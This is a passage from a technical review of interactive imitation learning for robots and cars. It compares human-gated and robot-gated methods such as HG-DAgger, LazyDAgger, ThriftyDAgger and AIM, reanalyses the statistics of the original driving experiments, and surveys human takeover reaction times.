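Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, observed that SafeDAgger interrupts people too often. They defined the supervisor's burden as

$$B = L \cdot C + D$$

where $C$ is the number of switches in either direction, $D$ is the number of actions the human performs, and $L$ is the time one switch costs, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches and cost $20L + 20$. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost $4L + 20$. If a switch takes as long as five actions, that is 120 against 40, for the same number of labels.

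LazyDAgger calls the human in the same way as SafeDAgger but is slower to hand back control. While the human drives, the robot can compare the human's action with the one the learner would have taken, so it no longer needs the classifier's prediction. The learner resumes only when this difference falls below a stricter threshold than the one that triggered the call. A thermostat similarly turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't keep switching around 20. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the human's actions during training to collect corrections from a wider range of states.

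Hoque and colleagues tested both rules on a real robot that smoothed, aligned and folded a piece of fabric, with ten trials each. The policy did not learn during these trials, so the results show how well each rule obtained help, not how well it trained the robot. With LazyDAgger's rule, the robot and its human helper completed 8 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 for SafeDAgger's. LazyDAgger's rule also led to fewer switches (21 instead of 53), although the human performed more actions (43 instead of 34). By the formula, LazyDAgger burdens the human less if a switch takes longer than 0.28 actions, which almost any real switch would, since each action here was a whole pick-and-pull movement.

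#### Familiar but risky states

A rule that switches control based on the robot's doubt treats familiar states as safe, a weakness that Menda and colleagues acknowledged. Some tasks have a bottleneck, a stage that occurs in every demonstration but leaves little room for error, such as placing a ring over a peg. The members of an ensemble may agree closely on an action at that stage even though it misses the peg.

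*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) therefore adds an estimate of risk. Another network learns to predict how likely the learner is to complete the task from its current state, and the robot calls the human if the state is too novel or success too unlikely. The human keeps control until their actions differ from the learner's by less than the average amount and the estimated risk is below its median. The user states how often the robot may ask for help, for example at 1% of time steps, and the method sets the two thresholds for calling the human from the values it has already recorded, so the user doesn't have to tune them by hand.

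In a simulated peg task, the trained policy succeeded in 73 of 100 trials when training used both the novelty and risk signals, but in only 49 when it used either signal alone.

#### Learning when a person would step in

The most recent of these methods is the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM). In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue that uncertainty poorly predicts when a human would intervene. In one of their simulated drives, the expert intervened when the car ahead suddenly turned right, but the ensemble's disagreement had not signaled a problem. Later in training, the ensemble disagreed strongly at a curve the learner could already handle, which would have triggered a needless request.

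AIM learns a score for each combination of state and action, which should be high where a human would intervene:

1. The expert gates the first one or two runs, as in HG-DAgger, to provide initial data.
2. Training pushes the score towards −1 for the expert's recorded actions. For the learner's actions in the same states, it pushes the score towards +1 if they differ too much from the expert's.
3. A second training term passes scores back from each step to the one before, so that the steps leading up to a mistake also score high and the request can come early.
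4. The robot calls the expert when its score is higher than about 95% of the scores in its own driving data. The learner resumes once the difference between the two actions is no larger than average.

As the learner improves, fewer of its actions differ from the expert's and the scores fall. Without the second training term, the success rate in the driving simulator dropped from 82% to 57%.

### Do robot gates beat the human gate?

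Both *ThriftyDAgger* and Cai and colleagues include HG-DAgger in their comparisons. These are the success rates of the trained policies acting alone:

| Task | Expert | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion, simulated | person | 57% | 73% | not tested |
| Cable routing, real robot | person | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 | not tested |
| Driving, simulated | neural network | 61% | 58% | 82% |
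| Navigating four rooms, simulated | neural network | 20% | 42% | 63% |

The robot gates do well, but the methods did not receive equal amounts of data. In the peg task, ThriftyDAgger's strict handback rule kept the human in control for longer, at about 44 actions per successful training run compared with about 20 under HG-DAgger. Some of its 16-point advantage may come from having more labels. On the real robot, the amounts of data were similar, and the results differed by two trials out of 15, which could easily be chance.

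Cai and colleagues gave every method 2,000 steps of the expert's time. Under HG-DAgger, watching counts as expert time, so the expert spent over half of those steps watching and supplied about 900 labels. Under AIM, nobody watches between the robot's requests, so the expert supplied about 1,900 labels, and the learner drove thousands of further steps unsupervised. Counting this way is reasonable if human time is what matters, but it doesn't show that the robot chose better moments to learn from. When they trained new policies from scratch on the collected labels, the labels AIM requested were about as useful as those from another human-gated method.

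The simulated comparisons use a neural network as the expert, so they leave out the main human weakness with each kind of gate. A person may get bored or distracted while watching the robot under a human gate, or need time to work out what is happening when a robot gate hands over control.

*ThriftyDAgger* reports a study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots inserting pegs. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots continuously, and the robots completed 5.1 insertions on average. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a card-matching game until a robot requested help, and the robots completed 9.2. They also reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger. SafeDAgger, too, lets the robot decide when to switch control, but its robots completed only 3.0 insertions, with 22 interruptions, so letting the robot decide by a poor rule was worse than leaving the decision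 to the human.

### What each gate misses

A human gate depends on the person's attention. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) points out that someone must watch constantly and react fast enough, without knowing how many corrections the policy will need. The person also has to judge when to hand back control, which Hoque and colleagues describe as guessing how the robot will behave next. People also take over late, and *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) found signs that the 30 time steps before a takeover contain both good and bad driving.

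The results may also depend on who the supervisor is. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) compared a skilled and an unskilled operator on a robot that pushes an object into position. The skilled operator completed the task in 99 steps and the unskilled one in 125. After an hour of HG-DAgger training, the success rate averaged 63% over the two operators, but the lower end of the confidence interval was 40%. That interval comes from one training run per operator, so it is only weak evidence of how much skill matters.

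A robot gate can't request help with a problem that doesn't show up in its signal. In both of LazyDAgger's failures in the fabric task, the classifier didn't predict that the robot's action was far from what the human would have done. The confident merges in Chernova and Veloso's highway simulation were the same sort of failure. *Physical AI* notes that ThriftyDAgger is only as good as its estimates of novelty and risk. Those estimates also come from the robot's own observations, so if no sensor detects a pothole, neither the policy nor its gate can respond to it, but a person looking through the windscreen can.

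### Choosing a gate

Most of the objections to switching control by coin toss don't apply when the expert is a program. A program labels equally well whether or not its actions take effect, and a crash in simulation does little harm. The choice between a human gate and a robot gate arises when a person does the teaching.

Letting the human switch control works well for a single robot that moves fast or could hurt someone. A person has to watch such a robot anyway, so this adds no extra work, and the robot can't stop in the middle of a lane to wait for help. Human switching also works well when a person can see hazards that the robot's sensors can't detect. It works poorly when danger develops faster than people can react.

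Letting the robot decide when to switch control makes more sense when one person looks after several robots, each robot can safely pause, and earlier runs have shown that the robots' requests for help catch most failures. LazyDAgger relies on such pauses, which also give the person time to look at the scene before acting.

Whether the human or the robot should switch control may also change during training. At first the robot fails often, so a supervisor who is watching has to step in often, and the robot has little data from which to learn when to ask for help. Later, failures are rare and watching becomes tedious, but the robot has more data to learn from. AIM switches to robot gating after only one or two human-gated runs, but Cai and colleagues have tested it only with simulated experts that supervise without mistakes.

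## What the original driving experiments found

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavioral cloning on one driving task, in simulation and on a real car. HG-DAgger did best in both settings, but the car test was too short to show that it was better than DAgger. They also checked whether the doubt threshold $\tau$ could identify situations where the finished policy drives badly.

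### The task and the training budget

The car had to weave between parked cars on a one-way road with two lanes, each 3 meters wide. In training, the team placed the parked cars 30 meters apart, plus or minus a random amount of up to 5 meters, and picked each parked car's lane at random. When two parked cars in a row are in the same lane, the moving car can stay in the other one, so it needs to change lanes only about once every 60 meters.

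The policy chose a steering angle and a speed from its seven input numbers. The simulated car followed a "bicycle model", which treats the two wheels on each axle as one. Its dimensions came from the real test car.

The team counted collisions and road departures and divided both by the distance driven. A departure counted only if the car's center of mass left the road, so a car could have almost half its width over the edge without being counted.

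All three methods began with the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labels. Each then added 2,000 labels in each of five rounds, for a total of 20,000, except that HG-DAgger collected fewer in its last round because its policy by then rarely needed correcting. The added labels came from more demonstrations for cloning, from drives with the coin toss for DAgger (as $\beta$ fell from 0.85 to 0.44), and from corrections for HG-DAgger.

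The learning curves compare the methods by number of labels, not by how much of the driver's time they take. DAgger needs 2,000 time steps to collect 2,000 labels. With an intervention rate of 12%, HG-DAgger would need almost 17,000 time steps to collect the same number, and the driver would have to watch throughout.

### Learning curves in simulation

After each round, the team tested every policy on the same eight randomly selected layouts of parked cars and starting positions. HG-DAgger's collision and departure rates improved faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods. DAgger's rates became unstable in the later rounds, which Kelly and colleagues tentatively attribute to perceived actuator lag.

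One way to test this hypothesis is to replace the human driver with a program, which lag can't confuse. *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) did this with a one-tenth-scale race car. The expert was a path-following program that knew the car's exact position, while the learner had only distance readings from a laser scanner. For HG-DAgger, the program took over whenever its speed or steering command differed from the learner's by more than a set amount.

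Each policy trained in simulation on 20,000 labels and then drove the real model car at 3 meters per second. The cloned policy covered 6.4 meters, the DAgger policy 8.5 and the HG-DAgger policy 37.7, and none finished a lap. So HG-DAgger can beat DAgger by a wide margin even when the expert's labels are equally good under both, perhaps because corrections concentrate the labels where the learner is going wrong. Lag may still have made things worse for a human driver, but a gap like the one in Kelly and colleagues' simulation can occur without it.

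The racing result is also limited, because Sun and colleagues report a single distance for each method on the real car and their gate is a computed rule, closer to SafeDAgger's than to a person's judgment. The large gap between DAgger and HG-DAgger appeared only on the real car. On the simulated training track, with a medium-speed expert, DAgger's policy finished a lap in 25.9 seconds and HG-DAgger's in 25.1.

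The paper doesn't state how many people drove or how many times the team repeated the training, which limits what the original learning curves can show. The error bars show a standard deviation, but testing on eight layouts only measures how much one policy's results vary from road to road. It doesn't measure how different the policy would have been with another driver, or with the same data and a different random start to the training. DAgger's "instability" appears in just a few points on a graph, since there were five rounds after the initial cloning, and some of the movement could come from retraining. The consistent ordering of the methods is better evidence than the shape of any one curve.

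### About a kilometer on a real car

The carmaker SAIC provided the test vehicle, an MG GS compact SUV with laser scanning and precise positioning. The road and the parked cars existed only in software, but the driver at the auxiliary wheel and pedals could see them. A separate safety driver monitored the car.

This arrangement let the team test takeovers on a real car without anything solid to hit. However, the policy received the distances to parked cars as numbers and didn't have to detect the cars with a camera or a laser, so the test can't show how well the method works when sensors miss an obstacle or misjudge its position.

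The team tested the policies on five fixed layouts. The published totals cover the first 5,000 samples from each method:

| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Departures per km | Bhattacharyya distance from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 1 | 6 | 5.8 | 0.1173 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1057 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 |

The paper gives no distances, but two of them can be calculated from the rates. The cloned policy had one collision at a rate of 0.973 per kilometer, so it drove 1,028 meters, and the same calculation gives 980 meters for DAgger. HG-DAgger had no events to calculate from, but it had the same number of samples, which suggests that it also drove about a kilometer. At 4 to 5 meters per second, the starting speed in one of the team's simulated tests, a kilometer takes about four minutes.

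#### What zero failures can show

Suppose that failures happen independently of each other and that a policy produces $\mu$ of them per kilometer on average. The chance of seeing none in one kilometer is then $e^{-\mu}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean kilometer, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$e^{-\mu} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$$

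HG-DAgger's policy could therefore leave the road up to three times per kilometer and still have a reasonable chance of a perfect score in this test. *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for particle physicists, lists the same limit of 3.00 for zero events. For one event, its 95% limits are 0.051 and 4.74 (each taken on its own), so DAgger's true rate could be from about one departure in 19 kilometers to almost five per kilometer. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so HG-DAgger's policy could even be the worse of the two.

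Comparing the two policies directly also shows that one road departure against zero is little evidence of a difference between them. If both were equally likely to leave the road, a single departure would come from DAgger half the time. The same is true of the collisions.

The comparison with cloning is stronger. If the two policies were equally likely to leave the road, the chance of all six departures coming from the cloned policy would be 1 in 64. This assumes the departures were independent. But a policy that turns back too late after passing one parked car will make the same mistake at the next, so the six departures might reflect one flaw that another round of training could have removed.

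The small number of layouts is another problem. Every policy drove the same five, so an easy road couldn't favor one method. But DAgger failed only twice, so by these measures it did exactly as well as HG-DAgger on at least three of them. For comparison, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and how researchers evaluate them, calculates that it takes 57 matched pairs of trials to separate two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points.

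Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the small amount of driving limits the statistical significance of their results. They write that readers should take the results mainly as a sign that the method deserves further testing on real vehicles.

A little more driving might have shown whether HG-DAgger's policy stays on the road better than DAgger's. If DAgger's policy leaves the road once per kilometer and HG-DAgger's never does, driving 5 kilometers with each would produce about five departures against none. If the two policies were equally good, all five departures would come from DAgger's only once in 32 tries. Five kilometers is about 20 minutes of driving per method at the speeds above, although the team had to interrupt some tests when pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area. That much driving would still not show whether either policy is safe on public roads. Kalra and Paddock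 estimate in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating an autonomous car's reliability in terms of deaths and injuries takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

#### Steering like a human

The last column of the table measures how closely each policy's steering resembles the human driver's. The Bhattacharyya distance compares two distributions, here the share of time that the policy and the human spend at each steering angle. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two shares for angle $i$, the distance is

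$$D_B = -\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

The distance is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. HG-DAgger's distance is 21.1% smaller than DAgger's, which Kelly and colleagues interpret as more human-like driving. The difference looks smaller without the logarithm used to calculate the distance. The overlap before taking the negative logarithm, which is 1 for a perfect match, is about 0.92 for HG-DAgger, 0.90 for DAgger and 0.89 for cloning.

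This measure also doesn't account for when the steering happens. A policy that swerved left whenever the human would swerve right could still get a perfect score, as long as it used each angle as often as the human did. The racing experiment shows that the measure can be only loosely related to success. On a simulated track that was new to the policies, Sun and colleagues measured a steering distance of 0.60 for DAgger, which drove 8.9 meters. A cloned policy trained further by trial and error had almost the same steering distance, 0.59, but drove 151 meters and completed a lap.

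The recorded paths may be more useful than the score. HG-DAgger's policy kept further from the edge of the road than DAgger's did, which left it more room for error. Because there were so few departures to count, measuring how close each policy came to the edge would have used far more of the data.

### Does the doubt threshold find the danger?

For each finished policy, $\tau$ separates an estimated permitted set $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$, where the networks mostly agree, from all other situations. Kelly and colleagues tested this division in simulation by starting the policy in random situations inside and outside the set. In both groups, the car started with a heading within 15 degrees of the road's direction and a speed of 4 to 5 meters per second. These limits were meant to exclude extremely dangerous starts, which any measure of risk would catch.

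| Starting situation | Collisions per km | Departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 seconds |
| Outside $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 seconds |

The policy collided one-twelfth as often and left the road one-twentieth as often when it started inside the set as when it started outside. When it did leave the road, it returned sooner.

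The paper doesn't give the number of events behind these rates, but it can be roughly estimated. The two rates for starts inside the set are identical to three digits. If each is a total count divided by the total distance, there were equally many collisions and departures, perhaps one of each in 1.6 kilometers or three of each in 4.9. On the same assumption, the rates for starts outside the set imply at least 38 collisions and 61 departures, in about 5 kilometers. Even if there was only one collision for starts inside the set, the 95% upper limit on that collision rate is 2.9 per kilometer, well below the 7.5 for starts outside it. So the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, unless a few very bad runs produced most of the failures.

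The range of starting positions is more worrying. The paper gives it as up to 6 meters to either side of the road's middle, but a road with two 3-meter lanes ends 3 meters from the middle. Taken literally, half of that range is off the road. The networks were probably trained on few examples from off the road, so their doubt there would be high and most of these starts would fall outside $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$. The departure rate would then partly measure how many cars started off the road.

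The printed range may contain a mistake. It also requires the nearest parked car in each lane to be less than 8 meters ahead, which can't happen on a road where parked cars are more than 20 meters apart. Until someone repeats the test with a clearer set of starts, the twelvefold difference in collisions seems safer to rely on than the twentyfold difference in departures, though off-road starts could have affected both.

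#### Maps of doubt

The second test used policies trained on the real car but involved no driving. The team divided the area around the car into small cells and estimated the doubt in each one by sampling along curved paths and interpolating between them. Cells with doubt above $\tau$ counted as predicted danger. The team then compared this map with the actual layout, counting a cell as occupied if it lay off the road or inside a parked car.

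If the threshold is too high, the map marks parked cars as safe, and if it is too low, the map marks open road as dangerous. Across 40 random layouts, the learned $\tau$ was close to the best possible value on every measure of accuracy that the team examined. The calculation of $\tau$ uses only the doubts logged when a driver decided to take over, not the positions of parked cars, so it could easily have been several times too high or too low.

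The result is also fragile. Kelly and colleagues show that raising $\tau$ by a fairly small factor makes the map mark dangerous areas as safe, and that lowering it makes the map too cautious. If doubt rises towards the edge of the road, a driver who habitually takes over late would record higher doubt values and so end up with a higher threshold. All 40 layouts test the threshold from the team's own training, so they can't show how much it would change with another driver.

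The map also makes the task easier than predicting failures on the road. Nobody drives through a parked car, so the training data contain no examples from inside one, and high doubt there is unsurprising. Free cells where a crash is already unavoidable are harder, such as the road just in front of a parked car when the moving car is heading straight for it. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their division into free and occupied space gets these cases wrong.

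#### Beyond seven numbers

The driving task suited the doubt measure because it has only seven inputs, so 20,000 labels can cover much of what the car will encounter, and because a parked car usually leaves one sensible choice of lane. The measure is less reliable when a task has several good solutions. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can go around a circle in either direction. Where the routes divide, the networks in an ensemble disagree strongly, even though the training data include plenty of examples from that spot.

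They also measured how well disagreement predicts failure on three simulated robot arm tasks: stacking cubes, pushing an object and plugging in a charger. They trained policies to succeed about half the time, ran each for 100 attempts and checked whether the attempts that raised an alarm were the ones that failed. Their alternative signal measures how well a single diffusion policy's proposed action fits the patterns the policy learned in training. On the camera-based versions of the tasks, this signal's F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed failures, was on average 42.7% higher than a five-policy ensemble's.

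Missed failures are the more serious problem for a driver who relies on the warning. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) used disagreement among five networks to train a simulated race car to drive from camera images. They set the threshold so that disagreement fell below it for 98% of the expert's driving. With one type of learner, which only issues commands within the range the car can execute, disagreement often stayed below the threshold even when the car drove badly or left the track.

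That is the failure one would fear from $\tau$ on a camera-based car, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Petrazzini and Antonelo trained each configuration only once, and their five networks learned only from expert driving, without corrections. Their measure also multiplies the disagreement by the learner's steering and throttle commands, so a car that drifts off the track with its wheel nearly straight and little throttle or braking scores low however much the networks disagree. Doubt isn't multiplied by these commands, so it would still reflect the disagreement.

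## Whether a supervisor can take over in time

Kelly and colleagues limit HG-DAgger to settings where people can recognize danger and react to it quickly, but they don't say how quickly. Whether a supervisor can take over in time depends on how long they take and how much time the robot's behavior allows. Timing matters even when nothing crashes, because the labels begin wherever the robot is when the supervisor takes over.

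### The time available

The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, decide that it is serious enough to act on, and get their hands or feet to the controls. The equipment adds its own delay, for example when the supervisor watches through a slow video link. The takeover succeeds only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{move}} + t_{\text{system}} < t_{\text{left}}$$

where $t_{\text{left}}$ runs from the start of the error to the last moment at which a correction would still work.

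Kelly and colleagues' driving task provides dimensions for an example. Their car is 1.5 meters wide and each lane is 3 meters wide, so a centered car has 0.75 meters of free space on either side. Suppose that the learner lets the car point 5 degrees away from the direction of the road. At speed $v$, the car moves sideways at $v \sin 5°$, which is about 8.7% of its speed, and its side reaches the lane line after

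$$t = \frac{0.75}{v \sin 5°}$$

The center of the car has twice as far to go. If the car is in the lane next to the edge of the road, its center leaves the road after twice that time, and Kelly and colleagues would have counted a road departure only then.

| Speed | Side of the car reaches the line | Center of the car leaves the road |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 1.7 s | 3.4 s |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 0.86 s | 1.7 s |
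| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.29 s | 0.57 s |

These times are slightly too long because the car is 4 meters long and at an angle, so its front corner reaches the line before the middle of its side does. At the lowest speed, the corner reaches the line after 1.3 seconds and the middle after 1.7.

The correction also takes time. If the driver straightens the car at a steady rate over one second, the car keeps drifting during that second at half its original sideways speed on average. The driver must therefore start steering half a second before the side of the car would otherwise reach the line, which at 5 m/s means within about 1.2 seconds. At 30 m/s, the car crosses the line even if the driver reacts instantly.

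A policy good enough to try on a highway would rarely be 5 degrees off. With an error of 1 degree at 30 m/s, the side of the car reaches the line in 1.4 seconds, which is still little time for a person who has to notice the problem on their own.

### Drivers who get a warning

Most of the evidence on human reactions comes from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Takeover time here is the delay between a warning, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first steering, braking or button press. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, with condition averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

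The longest of these came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it reflects how long they chose to wait. People generally take longer when they have more time. In urgent conditions, where a collision was at most 8 seconds away or drivers were told to react as fast as possible, the average was 2.25 seconds.

Comparisons within single studies are the best guide to what slows drivers down or speeds them up:

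| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s (few studies) |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s (few studies) |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s (few studies) |
| Warning instead of no warning | −0.58 s |
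| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

An HG-DAgger supervisor has some advantages that should make them faster than these drivers. The supervisor watches the road instead of a phone, takes over many times in a session, and can keep their hands on the wheel, whereas the meta-analysis covered only drivers with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. But the supervisor gets no warning, and only 34 of the 520 averages come from conditions without a warning.

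Average takeover times are also a poor guide to safety. Most people respond a little faster than the average, but a few respond much more slowly, and the slow responses cause the crashes. Zhang and colleagues add that the averages leave out drivers who never responded, which makes people look faster than they are.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reach a similar view in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a newer review of 100 articles. The review includes records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, much shorter than in the meta-analysis. They conclude that no fixed time allowance can suit every driver and situation, and that one based on the average will be too short for slower drivers.

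### Noticing without a warning

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment much closer to HG-DAgger's situation. A simulated car steered itself around a bend. At some point, without any alarm, its steering became slightly wrong and it drifted towards the edge of the road. Participants had to keep the car on the road, and they took control by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

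The experimenters varied how quickly the car would leave the road if nobody acted. If $F$ is this time in seconds, measured from the start of the failure, the average time still left when people took over was about

$$M = 0.33 + 0.36F$$

The reaction time is the difference between the two, $0.64F - 0.33$. For each additional second a failure left them, people took about 0.64 seconds longer to react and kept the other 0.36 seconds as a safety margin.

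Mole and his coauthors represented the car by a single point, so the matching time budget in the worked example is the 3.4 seconds until the car's center leaves the road at 5 m/s. The formula predicts a takeover after 1.9 seconds, with 1.6 seconds to spare. At that point the side of the car is just over the lane line. This is only a rough guide, because their car drifted at an increasing rate on a bend, while the car in the example drifts steadily on a straight road.

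The participants left the road in only 0.25% of trials. But each trial lasted 15 seconds and contained a steering error, so they knew something was about to happen. Someone supervising a well-trained policy may wait many minutes for the next mistake. Mole and colleagues predict, from the reactions they measured, high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures on real roads.

Most of the variation in the safety margin (61%) was between trials by the same person, and 35% was between people. Choosing a fast supervisor would therefore solve only part of the problem, because even someone who is usually fast is sometimes slow. Counting target letters in a stream of speech reduced participants' safety margin by about another 0.1 seconds and made their steering corrections about 12% weaker.

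Outcomes were worse in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, where automated steering reached its limits in a bend and none of the 32 participants managed to stay in their lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to start steering, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel. Nearly all of that range is longer than the 1.2 seconds available in the worked example at 5 m/s.

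In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers in a simulated city where the automation sometimes failed to detect a hazard. The drivers did not take over in about 15% of these events, although the hazard or a clue to it, such as a parked car hiding a pedestrian, was visible at least 8 seconds ahead. The average takeover came 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. This lead was 0.6 seconds shorter in darkness and 1.1 seconds shorter when the hazard was hidden at first.

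A supervisor can see a car drifting out of its lane, but the learner's failure to act, such as not slowing down for a pedestrian, is harder to catch. The learner's driving looks normal until the moment when a careful driver would have braked.

### What late takeovers do to the data

A supervisor who steps in late may still prevent every crash, so the session can look successful even if the data are poor. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the person takes over just before impact, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path, so it will need more corrections later for the same initial mistake.

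One could also argue that late takeovers are useful, since they take the data into states that prompt corrections never reach. The paper tests this on Humanoid, a simulated human-like body that is too complicated for a person to control, so a program acted as the supervisor. The program added up the learner's errors over a window of recent time steps and took over when the sum passed a threshold. A higher threshold meant a later takeover. HG-DAgger trained on datasets of equal size:

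| Delay before takeovers | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 |
| Average | 3,714 |
| High | 3,343 |

Long delays lowered the score by about 20%, so any benefit from training on the extreme states did not make up for the missing early corrections. Because the program's actions were equally good at every delay, the experiment isolates the effect of timing. A person who takes over late may also be startled and steer badly, which would lower the score further.

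In the same paper, people supervising a simulated car on a highway sometimes didn't react in time. At other times they saw the car slowly going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover, and sometimes they took control too late to prevent a crash. According to the paper, supervisors are also likely to become more patient as the policy improves, because they start to trust it.

If that is right, HG-DAgger may set its doubt threshold $\tau$ too high. It sets $\tau$ from the last quarter of the takeovers, when the supervisor would be most trusting, and taking over late can raise $\tau$.

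### When people step in, and how well they correct

HG-DAgger's formulas assume that a person takes over when the robot enters a bad state and then shows it what to do. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked how closely people follow this pattern. Eight people familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned, producing about 200,000 recorded time steps. The arm learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), with the human corrections as extra data.

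To judge the robot and the humans by the same standard, the team trained a separate reference policy for each task and an estimate of how quickly that policy could finish the task from any state. The robot or human is making progress when this estimated time falls.

People mostly took over after progress had stalled or reversed for a while. The quality of the robot's action at that moment hardly affected their decision. Compared with the best available action, it was about as good just before takeovers as at other times. Waiting for a stall does little harm on a tabletop, but it means takeovers come later than the mistakes that caused them.

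The instructions may partly explain the finding. Participants were told to step in when the robot's behavior was unsuccessful or when it wasn't making enough progress, which is close to what the analysis found. Stalls are also far from a complete explanation of when people take over. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a rule that predicts a takeover when recent progress is too low. On held-out test data, it predicted 61% of the moments of intervention, but only about one in six of its predictions was right. A rule based on the quality of the current action did worse, predicting 45%, with about one in nine predictions right.

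#### Corrections compared with demonstrations

The team scored each human action by how much it delayed the end of the task:

$$\text{suboptimality} = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the estimated number of steps to the goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $a^*$ is the reference policy's action in that state. A score of 1 means the action is as good as the reference policy's. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections averaged 3.16. If the reference policy needed 20 more steps from some state, a typical demonstrated action would mean about 38 steps to the goal, and a typical correction about 63.

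Similarly, in 30.1% of whole corrections, the robot ended up further from finishing than when the person took over. The human's action was better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

HG-DAgger relies on uninterrupted control to make corrections about as good as demonstrations, but such control is evidently not enough. A demonstrator starts from a familiar position with a plan, while a supervisor has to continue from wherever the robot got stuck, possibly halfway through an approach they would not have chosen.

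The scores probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they are calculated as if the reference policy were perfect. When a task has several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, a person who chooses a different one from the reference policy could get a poor score for a sensible action. The reference policy's estimates may also be unreliable in the unusual positions where corrections begin, since a good policy rarely reaches them. Participants could move, open and close the gripper but not rotate it, which may have made some recoveries clumsy. Even so, every participant's corrections were worse than their demonstrations.

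### Taking over too early

Telling supervisors to step in at the slightest doubt, to avoid late takeovers, wastes their effort in another way. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of takeovers for vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are large pretrained models that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions.

In one simulated task, a robot opened a drawer, grasped an object and put it in place. The policy could already do this, but it had trouble with the grasp after the experimenters changed the object's orientation. An expert program took over at one of six fixed time steps and finished the task, and the policy then trained on the expert's actions. Every version used the same number of expert actions.

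The retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78% of the time when the expert waited until step 80. An expert who takes over immediately uses many labels on opening the drawer, which the policy can already do, so fewer are left for the grasp.

The drawer result is consistent with the Humanoid result because "early" means different things in the two experiments. In Humanoid, the earliest takeovers came soon after the learner began to make errors, whereas in the drawer task, the immediate takeover came before the learner had done anything, so it amounted to a full demonstration. Together, the experiments suggest taking over shortly before or just as the policy reaches the part it can't do.

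#### Did human gating lose to demonstrations?

Zhao and colleagues also compared whole methods on 15 combinations of task and policy, again with equal numbers of expert actions. Human gating did worse than plain demonstrations in 12 of them. At face value, this would count seriously against HG-DAgger.

However, no human took part in these simulations. A program supplied the corrections, starting when a fixed rule detected a sign of failure. A person can often anticipate a failure, so the simulations test a supervisor who always steps in late. The program also kept control until the end of the task, whereas in HG-DAgger the supervisor hands back control once the robot is in a safe state.

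The count of 12 out of 15 also makes the gap look larger than it was. Across the 15 combinations, the reported success rates average 49% for demonstrations and 47% for the simulated human gate. Most of the losses were under 10 percentage points. In one of the other three combinations, where the robot had to pick up a model plane, it never succeeded after training on demonstrations but succeeded 63% of the time with the simulated human gate.

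TimelyDAgger, the paper's new method, lets the robot call for help and averaged 70%. It monitors the signals that pass from the part of the policy that processes images and language to the part that generates actions. When these signals differ too much from those in successful demonstrations, the expert takes over. On a task of stacking a green block, 88% of the labels TimelyDAgger collected covered the part of the task that had changed, compared with 24% for the failure-triggered rule and 49% for demonstrations. After training, the success rates were 81%, 29% and 49% respectively.

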